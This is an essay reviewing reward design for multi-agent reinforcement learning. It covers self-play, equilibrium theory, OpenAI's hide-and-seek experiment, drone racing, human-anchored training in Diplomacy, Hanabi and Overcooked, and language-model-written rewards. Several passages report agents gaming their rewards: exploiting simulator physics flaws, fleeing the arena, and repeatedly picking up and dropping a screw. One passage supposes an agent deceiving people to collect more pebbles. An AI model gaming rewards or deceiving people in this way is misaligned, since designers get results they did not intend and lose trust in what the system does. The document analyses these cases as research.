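An agent rewarded only for the final result can't collect bonuses by walking in circles. Outcome rewards also require less knowledge from the designer. Anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won a game of Go, but even experts find it hard to say what a single move was worth. Supporters of outcome rewards therefore specify only the result and let the agents train against each other, so that their opponents improve as they do.

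*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses Go as an example. Programmers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. DeepMind's AlphaZero received a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. By playing against itself, it found new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although it received no separate reward for either.

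### How opponents become a curriculum

When two beginners play each other, one of them usually wins. Suppose the winner happened to capture a piece. The learning algorithm makes the moves from won games more likely, so the next version captures pieces more often. Its opponent is a copy and does the same, so capturing is no longer enough to win. A version that also protects its own pieces has a small advantage until its copies protect theirs too. The agent keeps winning about half its games, but the games get harder. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum.

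Evenly matched games are also the most informative. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the agent wins with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even match but about 0.001 for an agent that wins one game in a thousand. When nearly every game ends the same way, the rewards give little information about which of the agent's moves helped. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Self-Play* that learning can stall altogether if one side loses whatever it does.

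*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents in a card game. Agents did best when they trained against their own current policy. Training against older saved versions, or only against a fixed hand-written player, gave slightly worse results, by at most about six percentage points. Older opponents might still be useful in longer training.

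### Why any equilibrium will do in a two-player zero-sum game

Two-player zero-sum games also provide a theoretical argument for self-play. Let $u(x,y)$ be player 1's expected return when player 1 uses policy $x$ and player 2 uses policy $y$. Player 2 then gets $-u(x,y)$. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for finite games of this kind in 1928:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

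The left side is the highest return player 1 can guarantee itself, whatever player 2 does. The middle is the lowest return player 2 can hold player 1 to. Both equal $v$, the value of the game, if the players may randomise. Shapley proved the same result for two-player zero-sum Markov games in 1953.

An equilibrium policy guarantees player 1 at least $v$ on average against any opponent, including opponents it never met in training. If the game treats both players alike, $v$ is 0, so an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average.

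It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the agents find. Suppose one training run ends in the equilibrium $(x,y)$ and another in $(x',y')$. Then

$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$$

The left inequality holds because player 1 cannot gain by switching from $x$ to $x'$ against $y$. The right one holds because player 2 cannot gain by switching from $y'$ to $y$ against $x'$, and in a zero-sum game a switch that doesn't help player 2 cannot hurt player 1. Exchanging the two runs gives $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$, so all four returns are equal. Therefore $x'$ is as good a response to $y$ as $x$ was, and $y$ is as good a response to $x'$ as $y'$ was. Player 1 from the second run and player 2 from the first are thus also in equilibrium, even though they never played each other in training.

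The theorem doesn't guarantee that self-play reaches an equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that always learns the best response to its latest version goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such cycles, in which agents forget how to beat their earlier versions. One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past policies. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this mixture approaches playing each move one third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

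Fictitious self-play wastes many games on weak old opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead picks an old opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to $f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])$, where the designer chooses $f$. With $f(p) = 1-p$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time comes up five times as often as one that $A$ beats nine times in ten.

### Where the argument breaks down

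The proof fails at the inequality $u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$ if the rewards do not sum to zero. Take the two cars on the narrow road, and let $x$ and $y$ mean that cars A and B keep left, and $x'$ and $y'$ that they keep right. If A keeps right and B switches from right to left, B loses 1. In a zero-sum game A would gain 1, but here A also loses 1, so the inequality would require $0 \ge 1$. Equilibria can also differ in value, as they do when both cars keeping right gives a reward of 2 and both keeping left gives 1.

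With three players, the argument fails even if the rewards sum to zero. Suppose we add a third player who has no choices to make and who gets −2 when the two drivers pass safely and 0 otherwise. All rewards now sum to zero, but the drivers face the same problem as before, because what B loses can go to the third player instead of to A.

Games between two teams, such as Dota 2, are a mixed case. If one controller chose all the moves for each team, the theorem would apply. If the teammates act separately, those from different training runs may follow incompatible conventions, as the two cars did. Agents trained by self-play can fail with human partners for the same reason.

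### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration of an automatic curriculum. In this OpenAI experiment, teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers trained in a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

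After that, the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. This penalty was the only part of the reward that was not zero-sum, and the reward included no term for boxes or ramps. All agents used copies of one neural network. Agents with separate networks went through the same phases but needed more games.

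| Phase | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, and hiders run away | From early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
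| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The figure for the last phase comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues separately measured training speed and found that reaching phase 4 took 132 million games and 34 hours with their default settings.

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last, but seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box moves with the agent that holds it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes during the preparation time. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider.

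The reward alone was not enough to produce this sequence. With the same reward but no walls, only four phases appeared. With no walls and one agent per team, there were only two, and hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. Training also needed large batches, since runs that learned from 8,000 or 16,000 short pieces of play at a time, instead of 64,000, never reached phase 4.

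For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone. These agents received a reward of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ for reaching a situation they had already counted $N$ times, so less familiar situations brought larger rewards. A lone agent moved boxes a lot when the count covered only box positions, but agents moved them much less when it covered everything they could observe. The curious agents also moved objects without apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better to complex environments because nobody has to choose what to count. However, they used movement as a stand-in for meaningful interaction, and they had designed an arena in which boxes and ramps were useful for hiding and seeking.

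Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five other tasks with the same kinds of objects. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than curious agents and untrained networks on three of the tasks. On a shelter-building task, they learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network, even though they had built forts in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

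### Do the exploits count for or against the view?

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several strategies besides box surfing that relied on flaws in the simulation. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena. Without the penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it indefinitely.

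Supporters can fairly point out that all these strategies achieve what the reward specified. The runaway hiders were hidden, whereas the robot in the corridor collected its bonus without finishing its task. An opponent can also sometimes correct an exploit, as the hiders did when they locked the boxes. The game's designers did not know box surfing was possible, so they could not have written a reward for it.

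Still, an outcome reward gives an agent as much reason to exploit a flaw in the simulator as to use a ramp, and competition adds pressure to find such flaws. A seeker that depends on flying off a ramp would be useless outside the simulation. Opponents are an unreliable safeguard because they only learn to stop exploits that reduce their own reward and that they are able to stop. To keep the hiders in the arena, the designers added a penalty for leaving, the kind of hand-written behavioural term that outcome rewards are supposed to make unnecessary.

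The same team's food protection game shows that results can be far from what the designers intended even without a simulator flaw. Seekers received a reward of 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and walled them in with boxes, which protected the food effectively. The exploits are good evidence both that competition produces inventive strategies and that a designer who cares how the agents win has to specify more than winning.

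### A test on real drones

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) tested competitive rewards on physical drones. They trained pairs of small drones in simulation to race through gates, then flew them in a hall. Earlier researchers had usually rewarded racing drones for every bit of progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues dropped this reward and instead rewarded a drone for passing gates and for finishing a lap before its rival.

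The competing drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block. They outperformed drones trained alone on the progress reward, particularly when there were obstacles on the track. The obstacles forced drones to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, which the progress reward penalised. The competitive policies also worked more reliably on real drones, although both kinds of policy had been trained in the same simulator.

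The reward that Pasumarti and colleagues describe as one for winning also included points for passing gates and deductions for crashes and abrupt steering. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its rival and 50 for completing the lap first. On a track with six gates, a drone that led throughout a lap would receive 110 points before deductions, only 50 of them for finishing first, while its rival could receive 30 for its gates. The experiment is therefore evidence for giving rewards at milestones instead of at every step, and weaker evidence for giving them only at the end.

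### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Silver and colleagues extend the argument from games to intelligence in general. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. These abilities include social intelligence, which means understanding other agents and dealing with them effectively. Silver and colleagues consider a single agent that treats all others as part of its environment, rather than describing social intelligence in terms of equilibria, as game theorists often do. An agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually get more reward, so they expect social intelligence to develop wherever it helps. If the others use many different strategies, the agent needs a policy that works against all of them. If the others learn, it may have to bluff or act unpredictably.

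They add that maximising reward can be better than playing an equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium policy breaks even on average against a player who always chooses Rock, while always choosing Paper wins every round. They also note that an agent's maximum reward is a single value, whereas a game that isn't zero-sum can have equilibria with different values.

This is true for one agent in a given environment. It is less useful to someone who trains all the agents at once, because two cars each maximise their reward whether they both keep left or both keep right. The social skills an agent learns also depend on the other agents it trains with.

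Silver and colleagues think the exact choice of reward may matter little. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a company. The example is about the abilities an agent would gain, but a designer also cares how the agent uses them. An agent that can persuade people to collect pebbles might get more pebbles by deceiving them. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience such learning would take.

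In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis as an explanation of intelligence. He lists social intelligence among the things that reward maximisation does not explain, along with knowledge, language and imitation.

Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to combining every aim in one number and proposes vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each aim. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley also made the objection to alignment researchers in a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022). If a delivery robot's reward is its speed minus a penalty for damage, a large enough gain in speed always makes up for a scratched car. With two separate numbers, the designer could require the robot to avoid damage first and only then compare speeds. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted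 combination of aims, but someone still has to choose the weights, as OpenAI did for Dota 2.

### Where self-play stalls

Recent work suggests that competition may not keep producing new strategies indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues argue that self-play often gets stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better. Because agents are rewarded only for winning, they have little reason to explore anything that doesn't soon help them win.

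To allow larger jumps, Dharna and colleagues had a language model write each policy as a computer program. They compared methods for doing this in Car Tag, where a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn freely. Each method wrote 250 policies per side. Only the method that looked for new kinds of strategy and kept the best of each kind had top policies that were strong on both sides, but statistical tests could not rule out chance. A control method, which did not show the language model its policies' scores, also wrote strong pursuers. The researchers suspect that the model already knew pursuit algorithms from textbooks and public code, so Car Tag may be a poor test of what competition adds.

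Competition can also make games harder without teaching agents anything they can use elsewhere. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that learning is open-ended only if agents discover skills they can recombine in other tasks, and that self-play may otherwise accumulate brittle policies and tricks for a single task. The argument is theoretical, but the hide-and-seek agents' poor results in shelter-building are consistent with it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that self-play between language models collapses by default unless someone controls the training data or ties the reward to reality.

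Repeating self-play with different random seeds adds only limited variety. *PopGen* (2026) studied a cooperative game in which agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each trained policy always went to the same landmark. Across five groups of four separately trained policies, each group covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one group all four policies went to the same landmark. The average is close to the $4\left(1 - (3/4)^4\right) \approx 2.7$ expected if each policy had picked a landmark at random. Self-play has no mechanism that makes a new run differ from earlier ones.

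Chance is a less likely explanation for the results in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game that *PopGen* also covers. Pairs trained by self-play mostly put onions into the pot and rarely fetched a dish or served the soup, so an agent that trains with them will rarely meet a partner that does the other jobs.

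## The case for anchoring agents to human behaviour

If several conventions earn the same reward, the reward function gives an agent no reason to choose the one people use. In the two-car game, self-play settles on a side by chance. A better learning algorithm or a longer training run would not change this, because the reward contains no information about which convention people use. Supporters of anchoring conclude that this information has to come from data about people.

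A designer who knows a convention can write it into the reward, for example as a bonus for keeping right. But people follow many conventions that nobody has listed. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mentions a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' habits instead of a solution it found in self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, because agents that developed their own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not end up using English.

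Unexpected human behaviour also does more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the human's best reply and expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on the human's best move and expects 8, but both get 1 if the human makes a different move. An agent that has only played copies of itself may therefore beat people and still be a bad partner for them.

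### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks a reward of 20, and a game lasts 400 steps. The researchers built five small kitchens and recorded about 16 games between people in each. They split the recordings in half and trained a neural network on each half to predict what a person would do next, a method called behavioural cloning. One network served as a training partner for agents, and the other took the place of a human in tests.

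The agents trained in self-play, or in a small population of other agents, scored very well with each other. They scored far lower with the stand-in human, and struggled to match even the cloned network, which only imitated people. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with the cloned partner did better, although they had the same reward function as the self-play and population-trained agents.

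Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the cloned partner earned more than the others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of the others in the remaining two. Overall, their advantage over both self-play ($p = 0.01$) and population training ($p < 0.01$) was statistically significant. The researchers left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$).

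Some failures came from conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected players to move in a set direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, at each stage of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of two pots and waited for soup from it while their human partners filled the other.

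These agents were not strictly anchored to human behaviour, because the human data determined only how their training partner behaved, and the agents themselves could play in any way that earned reward. A cloned partner also behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agents may have succeeded simply because they trained in more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also make agents more robust, but it didn't help.

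*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even agents trained with a human model get stuck in the easiest kitchen if a person leaves plates on several counters. Some stand in a corner, and others keep putting down an onion and picking it up again.

### Other-Play: avoiding arbitrary conventions without data

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to train agents to cooperate with strangers without human data. They begin with a game in which two players who can't communicate must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Agents that train together learn to pull the same one of the nine, since those give the highest reward. But two strangers who each choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine on average, for an average reward of 0.11. If both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands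 out, they would get 0.9 every time.

Other-Play finds this solution by changing the training partner. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. In every training game, the agent meets a copy of itself whose actions and observations have been relabelled at random. If $J$ is the team's expected return, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, the method looks for the pair that maximises

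$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

A policy that depends on an arbitrary label scores badly here, because the partner's label is usually different.

The two-car game shows the limit of this approach. Suppose each car keeps right with probability $p$. Half the time, the relabelling changes nothing, and the cars match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Half the time, it swaps left and right for one car, and they match with probability $2p(1-p)$. The average is

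$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every $p$. Other-Play needs something like the 0.9 lever to fall back on, and the road has none. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes both features in a miniature card game for testing language models, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play in the full version of that card game, Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point for each card, up to 25. Players can tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number, but hints are scarce, so a good team gives them extra meanings. Agents trained separately may not share these meanings. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean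 "play your second card".

The researchers trained twelve networks with each of four methods and then paired networks from different training runs. Two of the methods also trained the networks to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Method | Score with its training partner | Score with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
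| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with the training partner are nearly identical, so they cannot be used to predict how differently the agents do with strangers. The extra task alone raised scores with strangers more than Other-Play alone did, so relabelling is not the only way to discourage private meanings.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, tied on two and lost on three. However, it averaged over six points less with people than with other agents trained by Other-Play.

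Part of the gap may come from conventions that Other-Play does not rule out. Other-Play treats the five colours as interchangeable, but colours and numbers have different roles in the game, so agents can still settle on a convention based on either one. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with Other-Play tend to tell their partner to play a card by hinting at its number. To get agents that used colours instead, the researchers added a reward of 0.25 for every colour hint. A designer can therefore select a convention through the reward, but someone first has to find out which one the partners use.

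### Diplomacy: one game with and without cooperation

Diplomacy allows a direct comparison because people play both a two-player and a seven-player version, with almost the same rules. Players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give orders to all their units at the same time. An attack often works only if another unit supports it, and the two orders must match exactly. In the seven-player game, rivals therefore need to form temporary alliances. In the "no-press" variant they can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

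In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA through self-play, with no human data or reward shaping (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). In two-player Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. This fits the theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which it doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent finds.

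In the seven-player game, a player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3 per cent. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. They used SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, as a human-like opponent.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
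|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like agents, and SearchBot did terribly among copies of DORA. Even agents from two DORA training runs with the same reward and algorithm were bad partners for each other. The researchers take this as evidence that the seven-player game has several incompatible equilibria, like driving on the left and driving on the right.

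The agent that started from human play was far stronger in games with human-like agents, so human data helped self-play find a more compatible equilibrium. But the researchers got this result only by stopping training early and using a fixed model of human play to propose moves during training games. Starting from human play does not by itself keep an agent close to it, so later researchers added a permanent incentive to stay close to it.

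### The mathematics of the pull

Suppose an agent has to choose an action in one situation. $Q(a)$ is the return it expects from action $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that its anchor policy chooses $a$. The anchor usually comes from behavioural cloning. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

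The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the agent puts more probability on actions that are rare under the anchor. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, we add a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ and set the derivative for each action to zero:

$$Q(a) - \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right] - \mu = 0$$

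Both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's value.

In the two-car game, suppose recordings show that people keep right nine times in ten, so $\tau(\text{right}) = 0.9$. The agent's policy then depends on the values and on $\lambda$:

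| Value of left | Value of right | $\lambda$ | Agent keeps right with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | any above 0 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

If both sides are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the agent copies people. If left is worth more, the agent gives up some human likeness for reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$, lowering its probability of choosing right from 0.90 to 0.55 raises its expected reward by 0.07 and adds a penalty of 0.04.

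These values are fixed, but when two cars learn together, the value of keeping right depends on how often the other car does it. Suppose both conventions again give a reward of 1, and each car repeatedly applies the formula to the other's current policy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, two cars that start at the anchor end up keeping right almost always, but if both start by keeping right less than about 36 per cent of the time, they end up on the left. At $\lambda = 0.2$, they end up on the right wherever they start. A weak pull towards the anchor can therefore fail to correct a group that has already settled on the wrong convention.

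Jacob and colleagues based a planning method, piKL, on this formula. On each turn, the agent simulates many rounds of choices by all players. In each round, it applies a version of the formula that uses each action's average value against the other players' choices so far. They proved that the divergence between the agent's average policy and the anchor eventually falls to at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the agent's possible reward.

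### Anchored agents against people

Pure imitation tends to produce players weaker than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues found that planning anchored to human play recovers much of the lost strength, in some cases without making the agent's play less human. In chess, a network that imitates players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2 per cent of their moves. Adding a search that stays close to the network's choices raised this to 54.3 per cent. In Go, adding search raised the accuracy of predicting professional players' moves from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. In both games, the network with search also won over 85 per cent of games against the network alone. A little planning may make an imitator more accurate because people plan ahead too.

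In seven-player Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With only a slight pull towards human play ($\lambda = 0.001$), it scored about 5 per cent more than planning without an anchor and also predicted human orders better.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues used the same pull throughout self-play training to build an agent called Diplodocus. Their main change was to use several values of $\lambda$. When Diplodocus plans, it models each player's $\lambda$ as anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, which allows for players who calculate carefully and players who follow habit. It then picks its own move with $\lambda = 0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to human openings. The low value leaves it fairly free to exploit good opportunities, while it still models the other players as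 human-like.

The researchers tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, none of whom knew which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the four agents ranked as follows:

| Agent | Use of human data in training | Average score | Rank by skill rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, stronger pull | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
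| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, wider range of pulls | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to play against cloned humans | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The researchers caution that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger. The methods differed more clearly in games among a mixed group of AI agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13. An agent that started from human play but had no anchor afterwards scored only 15 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the anchor.

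### Human error and the size of λ

One objection is that an anchor also preserves people's mistakes. Suppose people choose action A 99 times in 100 and a better action B only once. By the formula, the agent prefers B only if B is worth at least $\lambda \ln 99 \approx 4.6\lambda$ more than A. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent will never choose it, however good it is. Anchored agents may therefore miss the kind of unexpected strategy that agents found through self-play in Go and hide-and-seek.

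Diplodocus partly addresses this objection by using a small $\lambda$ for its own moves and larger values to predict other players' moves. In some kitchens, Carroll and colleagues' agents, which used human data only to model their partner, did better with human partners than pairs of humans did.

An agent also has to adapt to its partner's mistakes and preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though this takes more moves. Agents trained only on the reward learn to make onion soup, which spoils the player's plan. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an agent has no partner to accommodate, and DORA beat top players in one without any human data.

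Another objection is that the designer also has to choose $\lambda$, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer doubles all rewards, $\lambda$ has to double too, or the pull toward human behaviour becomes weaker. One reply is that designers can test $\lambda$ by checking how well the agent predicts human games it has not seen. They still have to choose between human likeness and strength, as the two settings in Jacob and colleagues' experiment show.

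Using a range of $\lambda$ values makes the choice of any single value less critical. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied this idea to Hanabi, using different values of $\lambda$ to represent players of different skill. It kept the anchor fixed so that the agents would not drift away from human conventions.

### Whose conventions?

An anchor can only represent the people in its data. A self-driving car anchored to recordings from France would learn to drive on the right, which is wrong in Britain. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a public Hanabi test that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up to replace expensive human trials, also has this problem. All of its human games come from one website, whose players follow a set of strategies called the H-group conventions. The researchers argue that play still varies because players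 combine the conventions in different ways. But an agent could do well on this test and still confuse people who don't know the conventions.

Dizdarević and colleagues cloned these players, then improved the clones through self-play while keeping them close to the originals. In the two-player game, the two original clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11 and 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves. After anchored training, this happened in at most one game in a thousand. However, accuracy in predicting human moves fell from 66 to 63 per cent for one agent and from 71 to 63 per cent for the other.

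The researchers also repeated the training without the pull toward human behaviour. The agents started from the same clones but soon played badly even with copies of themselves. They recovered slowly, which the researchers attributed partly to the training settings. They also cooperated poorly with the anchored agents.

Supporters can reply that conventions are local, so an agent has to learn them locally, and that fitting a new anchor is easier than writing down a community's habits. Fitting a new anchor works if the designer knows where the agent will be used and has recordings from there. It doesn't help an agent that will meet people from several communities and can't tell which community each person belongs to.

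### Can agents do without human data?

The challenge also tests how much data anchoring needs. Dizdarević and colleagues released fewer than 2,000 two-player games, kept the rest private and used the anchored agents as test partners. The initial leaderboard for two players included these results:

| Training method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with a cloned partner | Full private set | 22.59 |
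| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Learning with a cloned partner | Small public set | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play with an anchor | Small public set | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Cloning alone | Small public set | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning, designed to avoid arbitrary conventions and assumptions about the partner, used no human data but did better than every method that used the small human dataset. An anchor fitted to the small dataset improved only modestly on plain self-play. With the full dataset, learning with a cloned partner came close to the test partners' own score of 22.76.

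This result weakens the claim that only data about people can help, at least in Hanabi, where much of what a good hint should mean follows from the rules. It also shows that poor data can make a poor anchor. The top-scoring agent learned from the same games as its test partners, so its score calls for some caution. Those partners are also only imitations of people, and Dizdarević and colleagues list games with real people as future work. The ranking differed with three players, where the anchored agent scored 14.03 and the agent with a cloned partner scored 11.89, both on the small set. The three-player test did not include off-belief learning.

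Agents can also receive some human knowledge as text. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 in the two-player game when given only a description of the situation, and 9.91 when also given a description of the H-group conventions. With three players, describing the conventions made almost no difference. These figures come from 100 games instead of the usual 1,000.

Other researchers try to prepare agents to work with people by training them with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used the CoMeDi method to generate several conventions for *Overcooked* and trained an agent to handle all of them. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only this agent scored better on average than an expert human partner, though the evidence was modest ($p = 0.045$). The convention from ordinary self-play matched people well in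 about half of the situations where the convention mattered, so the agent needed the others too.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners. It reports better coordination with people than earlier methods achieved, in a study where 73 participants played with six kinds of agent.

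Varied training helps most when an agent has time to observe its partner. For example, an agent that has practised both directions in the ring-shaped kitchen can watch which way a person goes and follow. But when two cars meet on a narrow road, they have to choose a side at once, and an agent that has practised both sides equally doesn't know which one people use.

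## The case for letting a language model write the reward

Large language models learn from human-written text, so they already contain some of the knowledge that anchoring takes from recordings, such as which side of the road people drive on in France. They can also write programs, and a reward function is usually a short program. A designer could therefore describe good teamwork in words and have the model write the reward function, including its terms and weights.

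In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that writing rewards by hand for groups of agents is becoming obsolete. They imagine warehouse robots that assemble furniture. An engineer has to decide how many points a robot gets for picking up a screw, how many it loses for a collision, and how to split the credit when two robots lift a tabletop together. After weeks of tuning, the robots collect points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw.

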